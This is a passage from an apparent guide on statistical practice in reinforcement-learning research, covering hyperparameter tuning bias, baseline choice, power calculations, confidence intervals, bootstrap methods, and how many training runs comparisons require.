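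They recommend starting with a two-stage procedure:

1. Run every configuration with a modest number of seeds and pick the one with the best average.
2. Run the chosen configuration again with new seeds, usually many more of them, and report only these runs.

The second set of runs played no part in the choice, so their average is an unbiased estimate of the chosen configuration's performance, but a biased estimate of the best configuration's, because the first stage may have picked the wrong one. Adding more new runs does not remove this bias, because they all depend on the same search, a problem that Bouthillier and colleagues measured in supervised learning. The procedure also leaves all the first-stage runs out of the estimate.

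Patterson and colleagues therefore suggest a variant based on resampling. The researcher resamples each configuration's existing runs with replacement, records the best average across configurations, and repeats this many times. The spread of the recorded values shows how much the tuned score depends on which runs were used to choose the configuration. But each repetition still scores the winner on the same runs used to select it, so resampling does not remove the upward bias, and the main score should still come from new seeds.

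Noisy hyperparameter selection can also put algorithms in the wrong order. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024), in *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, ran four algorithms on six small tasks, 250 times for each hyperparameter setting, which gave them a reliable ranking. They then simulated 10,000 papers that tuned and compared the algorithms using fewer runs. With three runs per setting, the order was wrong in 47% of the simulated papers on Acrobot and 54% on CliffWorld. With 30 runs, the figures were still 22% and 14%.

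### How sensitive the algorithms are

Eimer and colleagues varied 7 to 11 hyperparameters each for PPO, DQN and SAC on tasks ranging from a pendulum to a simulated humanoid, with five seeds per value. The worst value of a hyperparameter performed within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. One or two hyperparameters had most of the influence on each task, but not always the same ones. For PPO, the learning rate mattered most on Acrobot and the clipping range on Pendulum, so a researcher who tunes only the learning rate can miss the most important setting.

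Performance mostly changed smoothly as they changed a value, and the hyperparameters interacted little. This should make automatic tuning fairly easy. The larger obstacle was the difference between seeds. Eimer and colleagues tuned PPO on Acrobot, where lower scores are better, with a budget of ten full runs, and tested the chosen settings on ten new seeds:

| Search method | Tuning seeds per configuration | Score on tuning seeds | Score on new seeds |
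|---|---|---|---|
| DEHB | 1 | 71 | 341 |
| DEHB | 3 | 76 | 381 |
| DEHB | 5 | 79 | 465 |
| Random search | 1 | 78 | 137 |
| Random search | 3 | 88 | 99 |
| Random search | 5 | 89 | 117 |

DEHB is a search program that tests many configurations briefly and continues only the promising ones. The settings it chose scored more than four times worse on new seeds. More tuning seeds helped random search up to a point but did not help DEHB here. The new-seed scores vary widely between repetitions, so the individual figures are rough.

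Gaps this large are possible because runs often either succeed or fail. Patterson and colleagues' 2024 benchmark study found that about 70% of DQN runs on Cartpole with default settings scored around 20, while the other 30% scored around 250. If researchers tried ten configurations that all behaved like this, with one seed each, the chance that at least one would look successful would be $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97%.

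Adkins and colleagues measured how much of an algorithm's performance depends on retuning it for each environment. They rescaled scores so that different environments were comparable, then defined sensitivity as

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e} \max_h \Gamma(e,h) \; - \; \max_h \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e} \Gamma(e,h)$$

where $\Gamma(e,h)$ is the rescaled score of configuration $h$ on environment $e$, and $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of environments. The left-hand term lets every environment have its own best configuration, while the right-hand term allows only one for all of them. Suppose configuration A scores 0.9 on HalfCheetah and 0.3 on Swimmer, B scores 0.4 and 0.8, and C scores 0.7 on both. Tuning for each environment gives an average of 0.85, the best single configuration is C with 0.7, and the sensitivity is 0.15.

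They tested PPO and six variants on five simulated robots, with 625 configurations and 200 runs of each, for a total of over 4.3 million runs. The variants rescale some of the numbers PPO learns from, which many people believe makes an algorithm easier to tune. The three variants that rescale the *advantage* (an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average action) all improved the tuned score, but they also raised the sensitivity, and for two of them the sensitivity rose by more than the score. None of the six variants both raised the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity.

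The measure needs many runs. With few, it would be positive even for an algorithm whose configurations were all equally good, because the left-hand term selects whichever configuration got lucky in each environment. It also depends on the chosen environments, and Adkins and colleagues warn that someone could hide sensitivity by adding easy ones. They left out configurations that diverged in more than 10% of runs, so the results don't show much about how easily a user might choose a disastrous setting. They found that plain PPO and one of its variants can swap ranks depending on how many hyperparameters the researcher tunes.

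Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested whether hyperparameter values that work well in one setting also work well in others. They varied 12 hyperparameters for two agents, DER and DrQ(ε), on the 26 games of Atari 100k. They trained for both 100,000 steps and 40 million frames, with five seeds, in about 108,000 runs. The best values mostly carried over from one agent to the other, which they found unsurprising because both agents build on Q-learning. The best values mostly did not carry over between the two amounts of training, and carried over least well between games. For example, the ranking of batch sizes on Kangaroo was sometimes the opposite of the ranking on Gopher.

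Adam's epsilon, a small constant used mainly to keep the optimiser from dividing by a number close to zero, was among the settings that most needed retuning when the amount of data changed. Few researchers would think to include it in a hyperparameter search. Obando-Ceron and colleagues conclude that no single configuration will do well on every game, and they question the common practice of tuning on three to five games and then running the whole suite.

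### Choosing a tuning rule

Each way of setting hyperparameters suits a different question:

| Rule | Question it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | How well does this released code work as it is? | The defaults suit the tasks their developers used |
| Tuning for each environment | How well can the algorithm do on this task? | Hides the cost of tuning; biased without fresh runs |
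| One setting for all environments | Does the algorithm work widely without retuning? | Penalises algorithms that need small adjustments |
| Equal tuning budgets | Which algorithm does better for the same tuning effort? | The answer may change with another budget |
| Score plotted against budget | How much tuning does each algorithm need? | Requires many trained agents |

Using a baseline's default settings requires no tuning but can be unfair to the baseline. In an example from Patterson and colleagues' guide, a simple new agent seemed much better than a freely available DQN on Lunar Lander, a small spacecraft-landing task. The DQN's defaults came from another environment, and it improved greatly once they retuned it. An easy way to guard against this is to compare on a task where the baseline's developers had reason to tune it well, using their settings for that task.

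**Tuning for each environment** suits a laboratory that wants to solve one simulator. It can also show whether a new idea has any potential, provided that the final score comes from runs that were not used for tuning.

The 2024 benchmark from Patterson and colleagues requires each algorithm to use a single hyperparameter configuration across all environments. The researcher runs every configuration a few times on each environment, rescales the scores, picks the configuration with the best average, and runs it many more times on every environment. Each rescaled score is the share of all runs on that environment, across algorithms and configurations, that did worse. Averaging over environments reduces noise, so the search needs fewer runs than tuning separately for each environment.

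They compared tuning separately for each task with using one setting for all tasks, on six small tasks. The ranking of the four algorithms stayed the same, but one of them, a neural-network version of Q-learning, did worse than random actions on CliffWorld and Lunar Lander when it had to use a single setting. Separate tuning had made it look reliable. The result matters most for people who can't tune the algorithm for each task, since those who can would avoid this failure. The procedure also selects settings and reports results on the same environments, so a claim about new tasks would still need held-out ones.

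**Equal tuning budgets.** Eimer and colleagues recommend giving all methods the same tuning budget, using separate seeds for tuning and testing, and reporting both sets of seeds along with the search ranges. A reasonable minimum is to try the same number of configurations for each method, such as six values for an algorithm with one hyperparameter and a three-by-two grid for an algorithm with two. This still favours the developers' own algorithm, because they have usually spent months adjusting it before the official search and know which ranges to try. Patterson and colleagues suggest putting the new algorithm at a disadvantage instead, for example by giving it a smaller network. If it still wins, its advantage under fairer conditions is probably larger.

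Tuning doesn't always require many runs. On three Procgen games, Eimer and colleagues compared IDAAC hyperparameters found by DEHB with hand-tuned ones that had taken 810 runs. DEHB's settings had a better average rank, 1.7 against 2 with 16 runs and 1.0 against 1.3 with 64.

### Scores plotted against the tuning budget

Reporting performance across a range of tuning budgets is more informative than reporting it at a single budget. The clearest example is offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from interactions recorded under an earlier policy, such as a hospital's past treatment decisions. The main difficulty is that the algorithm tends to overrate actions that rarely appear in the records. Most methods therefore keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, and a hyperparameter controls how close.

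Supervised learners can tune hyperparameters on held-out data, but in offline reinforcement learning, held-out data record only what happened under the policy that collected them. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* that one family of methods for estimating a new policy's return from such data is unbiased but becomes extremely noisy over long episodes. The other methods avoid this noise but have hyperparameters that also need tuning.

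In practice, researchers usually have a simulator and tune by running their policies in it. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, object that this uses the very interaction that offline learning is meant to avoid, and that papers rarely say how much of it they used. They argue that a method consists of an algorithm *and* a fixed range for each hyperparameter, the same on every dataset. Their evaluation then simulates tuning with a limited number of test episodes:

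1. **Train the policies.** Draw 20 configurations at random from the method's ranges and train one policy with each on the recorded data.
2. **Record their scores.** Run every policy in the simulator for many episodes and store the return of each episode. The average of a policy's returns serves as its true performance.
3. **Set up the tuning problem.** Pick 8 of the 20 policies at random, as if a user had trained only those.
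4. **Spend the budget one episode at a time.** At each step a *bandit* algorithm chooses a policy and draws one of its stored returns. The bandit balances trying policies that have scored well so far against trying those with few episodes.
5. **Score the current choice.** After every episode, see which policy the bandit estimates to be the best, and record that policy's true performance.
6. **Repeat.** Do steps 3 to 5 a total of 500 times and plot the average score against the number of episodes spent.

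At the left end of the curve, the user has tried one policy once, so the score is the average for a configuration drawn at random from the hyperparameter ranges. Towards the right, the curve approaches the score after unlimited tuning, which is what most offline papers report. The user chooses a policy using noisy results from single episodes, but the curve uses each policy's average over many episodes. A lucky episode can therefore affect the choice without inflating the score.

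Jackson and colleagues applied this to ten earlier algorithms on nine datasets. None did well on all nine. ReBRAC was best at some budget on five datasets, and IQL on four. Three of the algorithms learn a model of the environment, and their developers had tested them on simulated locomotion. On the other datasets, these three never ranked above sixth and never beat simple imitation of the recorded actions.

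Some curves dipped as the budget grew, which a plot of final scores alone would not show. *Distractor policies*, as Jackson and colleagues call them, caused the dips. These policies have a lower average return than the best policies but a higher maximum. Suppose one policy always earns 80, while another averages 60 but occasionally earns 100. A user who runs each once will prefer the worse policy whenever it has a good episode, and this becomes more likely as the user tries more such policies.

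The curves depend on the ranges, so a method with needlessly wide ranges looks worse at small budgets. The 500 repetitions also reuse the same 20 policies, so the confidence intervals miss much of the uncertainty about what another 20 training runs would produce. Jackson and colleagues then combined the best two algorithms into a new one, which did better than ReBRAC at every budget on six of the nine datasets. They had chosen its components from results on those same datasets, so its real advantage may be smaller.

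X's developers could draw a similar curve for online learning, with the tuning budget measured in whole training runs. They would resample 5, 10 or 50 of the configurations they had tried, pick the one that did best in its tuning runs, and score it on new runs. If X needs 50 configurations to beat PPO, a user who can try only five should probably stay with PPO.

### Tuning over a whole lifetime

In *continual* learning, an agent keeps learning for as long as it runs, because the conditions around it keep changing. Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2025), in *Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning*, criticise the usual way of evaluating such agents, which they call *lifetime tuning*. Researchers run each configuration for, say, 200 million frames, pick the best, and report its result over 200 million frames. This lets them choose settings with knowledge of the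 agent's entire future, which nobody would have when deploying one. In the paper's experiments, all the algorithms looked equally successful under lifetime tuning, but algorithms designed for continual learning beat the standard ones when tuning was limited to a fraction of the lifetime.

The 2024 version of their work describes the alternative, in which the designer of an agent that will run for $n$ steps may test configurations for only $k$ percent of them, or $0.01kn$ steps. The chosen configuration then runs for all $n$ steps with no further changes. Their DQN agents ran for 10 million steps, so with $k = 1$ the designer could test configurations for only the first 100,000. One task was a game of catching falling objects in which two of the agent's inputs swapped places every 10,000 steps. The other was a version of Cartpole that never ends. On both tasks, the selected agents did well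 early on, but their performance then collapsed.

The Cartpole result is perhaps more surprising because the task never changes. The agent failed only because it ran for longer than the designer had tested. Short tuning also tended to select larger learning rates. In the catching game it selected 0.001, while tuning over the full lifetime selected 0.0001. A high rate helps the agent learn more during a short test but can be harmful later.

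One objection is that 1% is an unreasonably short test and any short test will favour fast learners. Mesbahi and colleagues reply that the right $k$ depends on the experimenter's goals, and that the test should include some, but not all, of the changes the agent will face. In a larger task whose rewards switch every 150,000 steps, they allowed 20%, enough for the agent to see both sets of rewards once. The tuned agent started better than one with other settings but did worse over its lifetime. Performance improved as $k$ grew, so a plot of score against $k$ would be more useful than a result for one value. Lifetime tuning remains reasonable for a laboratory that only wants to solve a fixed simulator, because the test then lasts as long as the intended use.

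### A baseline tuned for the wrong amount of data

Baselines can be too weak even when researchers tune them. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimPLe, which learns to predict the next screen of a game and trains its policy on play simulated from those predictions. SimPLe did well after only about 100,000 steps of real play. It was compared with Rainbow, which replays stored experience instead.

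They did tune Rainbow, trying 12 combinations of three hyperparameters with five agents each, but only on Pong and with up to a million training steps. From this search, they chose to wait 20,000 steps before learning, update the network every four steps, and look three steps ahead when estimating returns. These were Rainbow's original values, which its developers had chosen for 50 million steps. In a test of 100,000 steps, an agent with these settings learns nothing for the first fifth and then makes about 20,000 updates.

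van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, changed only these three settings. Their Rainbow started learning after 1,600 steps, updated at every step, and looked 20 steps ahead, so it made about 98,000 updates in the same 100,000 steps. Its median score across the 26 games, with five seeds, matched SimPLe's after 70,000 steps and was about 25% higher at 100,000. It won on 17 of the games. It also used 3.2 million replayed samples, fewer than the 15.2 million that SimPLe generated from its model. This changed version is DER.

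The original comparison is therefore no longer evidence for learning a model, though learning one may still be useful, and van Hasselt and colleagues discuss cases in which it should help. The 20-step horizon lay outside the range that Kaiser and colleagues had searched, so running more seeds of the same search would not have found it.

### An omitted baseline

Researchers then compared new low-data algorithms mainly with versions of Rainbow. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, argues that this choice assumed, without stating it, that the best algorithm with plenty of data is also the best with little. Rainbow and the related C51 predict the whole distribution of possible returns for each action, and such methods performed best at 200 million frames. The simpler *dueling* network of 2016 predicts only the average return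 for each action, which it splits into the value of the current state and the advantage of that action.

Korkmaz ran seven older algorithms on Atari 100k. The scores are human-normalised, so 0 matches a random player and 1 a human:

| Algorithm | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| C51 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Double Q-learning | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
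| QR-DQN | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| IQN | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| DQN | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

Dueling has by far the highest median, but C51 and double Q-learning have slightly higher means. The median gap matters for judging DrQ, which trains a dueling network on slightly altered copies of the game images. The DrQ paper reported a gain of 82% over DER but did not compare DrQ with plain dueling. Korkmaz found that the gain over dueling was only 11%. When she used the scores from a later reproduction of DrQ, plain dueling was 15% better.

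Her comparison also has a weakness, because she gave the older algorithms the hyperparameters from the DrQ paper, which were chosen for an agent built on dueling. C51 might do better with its own tuning, so we can't tell from the table which older algorithm is best with little data. The criticism of the DrQ comparison is stronger, because the algorithm that DrQ modifies was the obvious baseline and, with the same settings, achieves most of the reported gain.

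### What the non-monotonicity theorem establishes

Korkmaz also proves a theorem about rankings that change with the amount of data. The setting is a simple kind of reinforcement learning in which the estimated value of an action is a weighted sum of $d$ given features. *Regret* is the total return an agent loses, over $K$ episodes, compared with the best policy. An earlier result puts the regret of a good algorithm, leaving out constants and some smaller factors, at about

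$$d\sqrt{K} + \sqrt{d}\, I K$$

where $I$ measures how badly the features can represent the true values. The left-hand part is the cost of learning $d$ weights, and the loss per episode from it shrinks as data accumulate. The right-hand part comes from the poor fit of the features, and no amount of data reduces the loss per episode.

After 10,000 episodes, the formula gives a large model with $d = 50$ and $I = 0.001$ a regret of about 5,070, and a small model with $d = 10$ and $I = 0.05$ a regret of about 2,580. After a million episodes, the large model's regret is about 57,000 and the small model's is about 168,000. The small model does better early because it has less to learn, but it keeps making the same errors. Korkmaz's theorem shows that one can always choose two model sizes and accuracies for which the ranking reverses between a low and a high number of episodes.

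This refutes the assumption that rankings must carry over. However, the theorem does not cover deep networks, which learn their own features. It also compares worst cases, so it shows only that the larger model must do badly on at least one environment in a specially constructed family. It does not predict where the ranking of dueling and C51 will flip, or how common flips are. It also does not support Korkmaz's stronger statement that results with plentiful data carry no relevant information about results with little data, because two rankings can differ in places and still be strongly related. Evidence about Atari has to come from experiments, and the measurements with dueling and with Adam's epsilon both suggest that rankings there depend on the amount of data.

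### Which baselines to include

The DrQ case suggests that a paper should always include the algorithm it modifies as a baseline, trained with the same amount of data and tuned for that amount. If a new method adds a component to SAC, comparing it only with PPO cannot show what the component contributes, even if PPO is better known. A paper that claims its method is the best also needs to compare it with the strongest published algorithm for the same data budget.

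Other baselines help readers interpret the numbers. Patterson and colleagues describe a reviewer who asked one of them to add a random player to a paper about the card game hearts. The agent already beat strong opponents, but readers had no scale for the scores. Adding the random player showed that both the agent and the other baselines were very good. A simple learning method can also provide a scale, as can an *oracle*, which has information or computing power that the other methods lack. If X comes close to an oracle on HalfCheetah, it has little room to improve there, and the laboratory should look for differences on a harder task.

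## Deciding how many runs to make and reporting uncertainty

The claim about algorithm X and PPO used 30 runs of each algorithm on each task as a placeholder. The number needed depends on how much scores vary from run to run and how small a gain the laboratory wants to detect. With too few runs, the laboratory may publish a lucky result or drop a good algorithm after an unlucky one.

### Where the variation comes from

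Patterson and colleagues compare the two main causes of variation between runs, random starting weights and different experience, to nature and nurture. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds several other causes, including the order in which an agent revisits stored experience.

Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah with identical hyperparameters, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two average learning curves were so far apart that a reader who saw only the plot would have taken them for two different algorithms. A t-test gave a p-value of 0.0016, which a valid test would produce for two identical algorithms only about once in 600 comparisons. Either the split was a rare accident or the assumptions of the test failed. The second explanation is plausible because they averaged the test over the whole learning curve, and neighbouring points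 on a curve are not independent.

### Why the run is the unit to count

Extra test episodes cannot make up for too few training runs, and a short calculation shows by how much they fall short. Let $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ be the standard deviation of the policies' true average returns, and $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$ the standard deviation of the returns of one policy's episodes. With $n$ runs and $m$ test episodes per run, the variance of the overall average is

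$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{nm}$$

Extra test episodes per run reduce only the part of the variance that comes from differences between episodes. Suppose the standard deviation between runs, $\sigma_{\text{run}}$, is 600 points and the standard deviation between episodes within a run, $\sigma_{\text{ep}}$, is 300. Five runs with 10,000 episodes each give an average with a standard error of 268 points. Ten runs with ten episodes each reduce it to 192, with 100 test episodes in total instead of 50,000.

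*How Much, Then Where* (2026), which trains language-model agents on multi-step tasks such as online shopping, warns that comparing individual test items understates the uncertainty, because all the items within a seed share one trained model. *When Do Options Help?* (2026), a study of agents that learn reusable sequences of actions, removes evaluation error by using environments small enough to calculate each frozen policy's value exactly. The study still used 350 seeds per condition in its main experiments, because exact evaluation does not remove the variation between training runs.

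### Four ways to describe the spread

A shaded band around a learning curve can stand for at least four different things. Suppose an algorithm's scores are roughly normal, with an average of 3,000 and a standard deviation of 600:

| Quantity | What it describes | With 10 runs | With 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | How much single runs differ from one another | 600 | 600 |
| Standard error | The typical error of the average | 190 | 60 |
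| 95% confidence interval | Plausible values of the true average | 3,000 ± 429 | 3,000 ± 119 |
| Tolerance interval | A range that, with 95% confidence, holds 90% of all runs | 3,000 ± 1,700 | 3,000 ± 1,120 |

For $n$ runs, the standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by $\sqrt{n}$. If the scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval is the average plus or minus the standard error times a multiplier from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the standard deviation being an estimate. The multiplier is 4.30 for three runs and 2.26 for ten, and it approaches 1.96 as the number of runs grows. A band of one standard error on either side of the average is much narrower, and with three runs of normally distributed scores it contains the true average only 58% of the time.

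More runs shrink the width of the confidence interval towards zero, but they do not make the algorithm more reliable. With more runs, the tolerance interval in the example would settle at about ± 990. The confidence interval is suited to comparing two algorithms' averages, but someone who plans to train and deploy a single agent should look at the tolerance interval.

An average and an interval don't fully describe scores that form separate clusters. Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car. The average final return was about −425, but most agents scored close to −450 and a smaller group close to −250, so hardly any scored near the average. A tolerance interval can be built without assuming normally distributed scores, by widening the range between observed percentiles, but this takes more data. Even the full range from lowest to highest score requires at least 46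 runs to cover 90% of all runs with 95% confidence.

### Calculating the number of runs

A *power calculation* gives the number of runs that an experiment needs to have a good chance of detecting a real difference. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation between runs, the same for both algorithms, and let $\Delta$ be the true difference between their averages. With $n$ runs each, the observed difference has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. The 95% interval excludes zero when the observed difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true difference has to lie another 0.84 standard errors further out, so

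$$\Delta = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad n = \frac{2\,(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

with $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ and $z_{\beta} = 0.84$. Here $\alpha$ is the 5% risk of finding a difference that does not exist, and $\beta$ is the 20% risk of missing a real one.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applied the formula to his own work on language models, where accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.05, or five percentage points. The table gives his results for 80% power and adds the chance of detecting the same gain with fewer runs:

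| True gain | Runs per method for 80% power | Chance of detection with 3 runs | Chance of detection with 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 23% | 61% |
| 3 points | 44 | 11% | 27% |
| 2 points | 99 | 7% | 14% |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. Small experiments also exaggerate the gains they detect. With three runs per method, the observed difference must exceed eight points before the confidence interval excludes zero, so if the true gain is two points, any experiment that detects it will overestimate it by a factor of at least four.

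Verma stresses that $\sigma$ must be the variation between separate training runs, not the variation between saved versions of one model or the sampling error from a finite test set. It is also hard to estimate. If the scores are normal and a pilot of five runs gives a standard deviation of 0.05, the true value could plausibly lie between 0.03 and 0.14. The number of runs needed to detect a three-point gain would then lie between 16 and 360. It is safer to use a deliberately high estimate, or one from a larger set of earlier runs.

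The laboratory can now replace its placeholder. Its claim requires the whole interval on HalfCheetah to lie above 500 points, so $\Delta$ is the distance between X's true gain and 500. If the true gain is 900 and runs have a standard deviation of 600, $\Delta$ is 400 and the formula gives 36 runs of each algorithm. If the true gain is 700, it gives 142, and if the true gain is exactly 500, no number of runs will give a good chance of confirming the claim. The claim also covers Walker2d. If the same figures apply there, 36 runs would give an 80% chance on each task but only a 64% chance on both. An 80% chance on both takes 47 runs of each algorithm on each task, or 188 in all. With the original 30, the chance of confirming the claim on both tasks would have been only slightly above 50%.

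### Getting more from each run

Reducing $\sigma$ can take less compute than adding runs. When Verma stored his model's weights in a compressed four-bit format, the standard deviation between runs fell to about a third, and the number of runs needed for the same claim fell from 56 to six or seven. But a method that varies less may still perform worse on average. Verma had earlier claimed from one seed that compression did not reduce accuracy, and he withdrew the claim after checking how many runs it required.

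Scoring each run over several late checkpoints also helps if performance fluctuates during training. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), the returns of two DQN variants typically had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points over the last 20 checkpoints of a run, compared with at most 0.6 for the paper's own method. Scoring only the final checkpoint of each run would have spread the DQN results more widely.

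Another option is to give both algorithms the same seeds and analyse the difference within each pair. If the paired scores have correlation $\rho$, the number of runs needed is multiplied by $1-\rho$, so a correlation of 0.5 halves it. Pairing works best where the seed controls most of what happens, as in the small tabular tasks of *When Do Options Help?*. It may save few runs with deep networks. When Agarwal and colleagues ran DER twice on Atari games with the same 100 seeds, the correlation between the two sets of scores was small because of random differences in GPU calculations, and two different algorithms would probably correlate no better.

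### The Atari 100k case study

Papers on Atari 100k mostly reported three or five runs, and occasionally 10 or 20. They usually compared algorithms by the median human-normalised score, calculated by averaging each game's runs and taking the median of the 26 averages. Agarwal and colleagues measured how much this median depends on luck, using 100 runs per game of each of five published algorithms: DER, CURL, OTR, DrQ and SPR. For each algorithm, they drew a smaller set of runs from the 100, with replacement, and recomputed the median, repeating this 100,000 times. This gives the range of results that a laboratory with, say, five runs might have published. The study took 18,200 training runs, including runs of a corrected version of DrQ and extra runs of DER, and used between 2,400 and 3,600 days of GPU time.

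The medians varied so much that some published comparisons may have been wrong. DER, for example, may be better than OTR, although the published scores suggested the opposite. Many experimenters believed that 20 or 30 runs were enough, but it took 50 to 100 to make the uncertainty in the medians acceptably small.

In another test, they compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Detecting a 25% improvement in the median took 25 runs, and a 10% improvement took 100. Even with 100 runs, the medians of SPR and an unaltered copy could differ by 20%.

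The sample median is also biased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment differs from the true median. Suppose one game always gives a score of 0.1, another always gives 0.2, and a third gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The true averages are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, so the true median is 0.2. With one run per game, the third game scores 0 half the time, which lowers the sample median to 0.1, so the expected sample median is 0.15. With five runs per game, the expected sample median rises to about 0.197, because the sample median drops to 0.1 only if all five runs of the third game score 0, which has a probability of 1/32.

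Agarwal and colleagues found that the size and direction of the bias depended on the algorithm, so it can distort comparisons between algorithms. For SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from the median with 100 by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average advantage over the corrected DrQ. The interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all scores, was much less biased and needed fewer runs.

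### The stratified bootstrap, step by step

The formula for the t-interval applies to a simple average of roughly normal scores. It does not apply to a median across 26 games, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the scores already collected. For one algorithm with ten runs on each of 26 games:

1. **Resample within each game.** From the game's ten scores, draw ten with replacement. Some runs will appear several times and others not at all.
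2. **Compute the aggregate.** Calculate the median, or whichever summary the paper reports, from the 260 drawn scores.
3. **Repeat.** Do this 50,000 times, which gives 50,000 versions of the summary.
4. **Read off the interval.** Sort the versions and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of the 95% interval.

"Stratified" refers to the rule in step 1 that scores never move between games, so each resample has ten scores per game, as in the real experiment. To compare two algorithms, the researcher resamples the scores of both, subtracts one summary from the other each time, and takes the percentiles of the differences.

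This interval is computed with the 26 games held fixed, so it covers only the uncertainty from the runs. Resampling the games as well gives much wider intervals, which show how much the result depends on which games are in the suite.

An interval's *coverage* is the share of repeated experiments in which it contains the true value. A 95% interval should have 95% coverage, but the bootstrap resamples the data to imitate drawing new runs, and this can work poorly with only a few runs. Agarwal and colleagues checked this for DER by treating the value from 200 runs as the truth. They drew 10,000 smaller sets of runs and counted how many of the resulting intervals contained that value. For summaries over the whole suite, coverage was good from about ten runs per game and too low with three. For the average on a single game, good coverage required at least 20 to 30 runs, and many games fell short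 of 95% even with 30. Coverage is better for the suite because, with ten runs per game, each summary uses 260 scores instead of ten.

With three runs on a single task, a 95% bootstrap interval is too narrow. One resample in 27 consists of the lowest score three times, and 1/27 is more than 2.5%, so the lower end of the interval is the lowest score. For the same reason, the upper end is the highest score. If the scores come from a symmetric distribution, all three fall on the same side of the true average a quarter of the time, so the interval contains it only 75% of the time.

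*How Much, Then Where* used three seeds and a bootstrap that resamples the seeds, then the test items within each seed. All three of its intervals for the new method's advantage excluded zero, but the paper acknowledges that their coverage is only approximate. It relies more on the new method's wins in all nine combinations of seed and environment, which are decent evidence that the method is better but not of the size of its advantage.

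The bootstrap also fails when every run has the same outcome, since resampling 50 successes always gives 50 successes and an interval of zero width. In that case, *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* uses a Wilson interval, a formula for proportions. When all 50 seeds reached one stage of the task, the interval for the success rate ran from 92.9% to 100%.

### How few runs are too few

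Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, reached a much less encouraging conclusion about small experiments. They chose eight standard algorithms and 14 small environments, such as Mountain Car and simple mazes, so that they could run each algorithm about 334,000 times on each environment and treat the results as its true performance. They simulated 1,000 experiments at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs of each algorithm on each environment, and built bootstrap intervals for each algorithm's average score over the environments.

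They required all eight intervals to be correct simultaneously, because a ranking depends on all of them. Eight independent 95% intervals would all be correct only 66% of the time. To compensate, they divided the permitted 5% error by 112, the number of pairs, which made each interval much wider than usual. When every environment had equal weight, the intervals still failed too often in small experiments. They state in the text that more than 100 runs are necessary, but in the plot's caption that 50 are enough, so the threshold probably lies somewhere in that range.

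They also tried weights chosen so that no algorithm could come first just because the weighting suited it. The resulting intervals were reliable with more than ten runs, but only because they were wide. With 100 runs their average width was 0.183, compared with 0.150 for equal weights, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs, especially when the leading ones were close. Comparing fewer algorithms or testing on more environments often made it easier.

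Agarwal and colleagues offer their tools for experiments with 3 to 10 runs, while Jordan and colleagues say that researchers should not trust bootstrap intervals from fewer than 100. They disagree partly because their tests made different demands. Agarwal and colleagues checked the intervals of one algorithm at a time over 26 Atari games. Jordan and colleagues required eight intervals to all hold at once over 14 environments, with scores rescaled by the other algorithms' results, which are also estimates. Ten runs per game therefore seem adequate for describing one algorithm's overall performance on a large suite, but there is little evidence that ten are enough to rank eight algorithms. The Atari test shows that three are too few for either purpose.

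Rare failures are a further problem, and no interval method solves it if the failures are missing from the data. Patterson and colleagues describe DQN on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task where about 5% of runs score extremely badly. A sample of ten runs has about a 60% chance of containing no such failure. In their example, four of the intervals they calculated from ten good runs missed the true average. The more cautious Bernstein interval contained it, but needed as many as 1,000 runs to detect a difference from another algorithm, compared with 30 for the bootstrap.

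They found about 20 runs sufficient for accurate bootstrap intervals on this task. That seems optimistic, since if 5% of runs fail, 20 runs have a 36% chance of including no failures. Seeing at least one failure with 95% probability takes 59 runs. A laboratory that worries about rare failures, as X's developers should if they want to install robots, needs to plan for them separately from the comparison of averages.

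Doing enough runs can take a prohibitive amount of compute. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that five runs on each of 50 or more Atari games take over 1,000 days of GPU time at the standard length, so 100 runs per game would take more than 50 years on one GPU. Jordan and colleagues advise researchers who cannot do enough runs to soften their claims about rankings and present the results as examples of what can happen. They also argue that, because of the compute required, benchmark comparisons should not be the only evidence for an algorithm.

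### Tests or intervals

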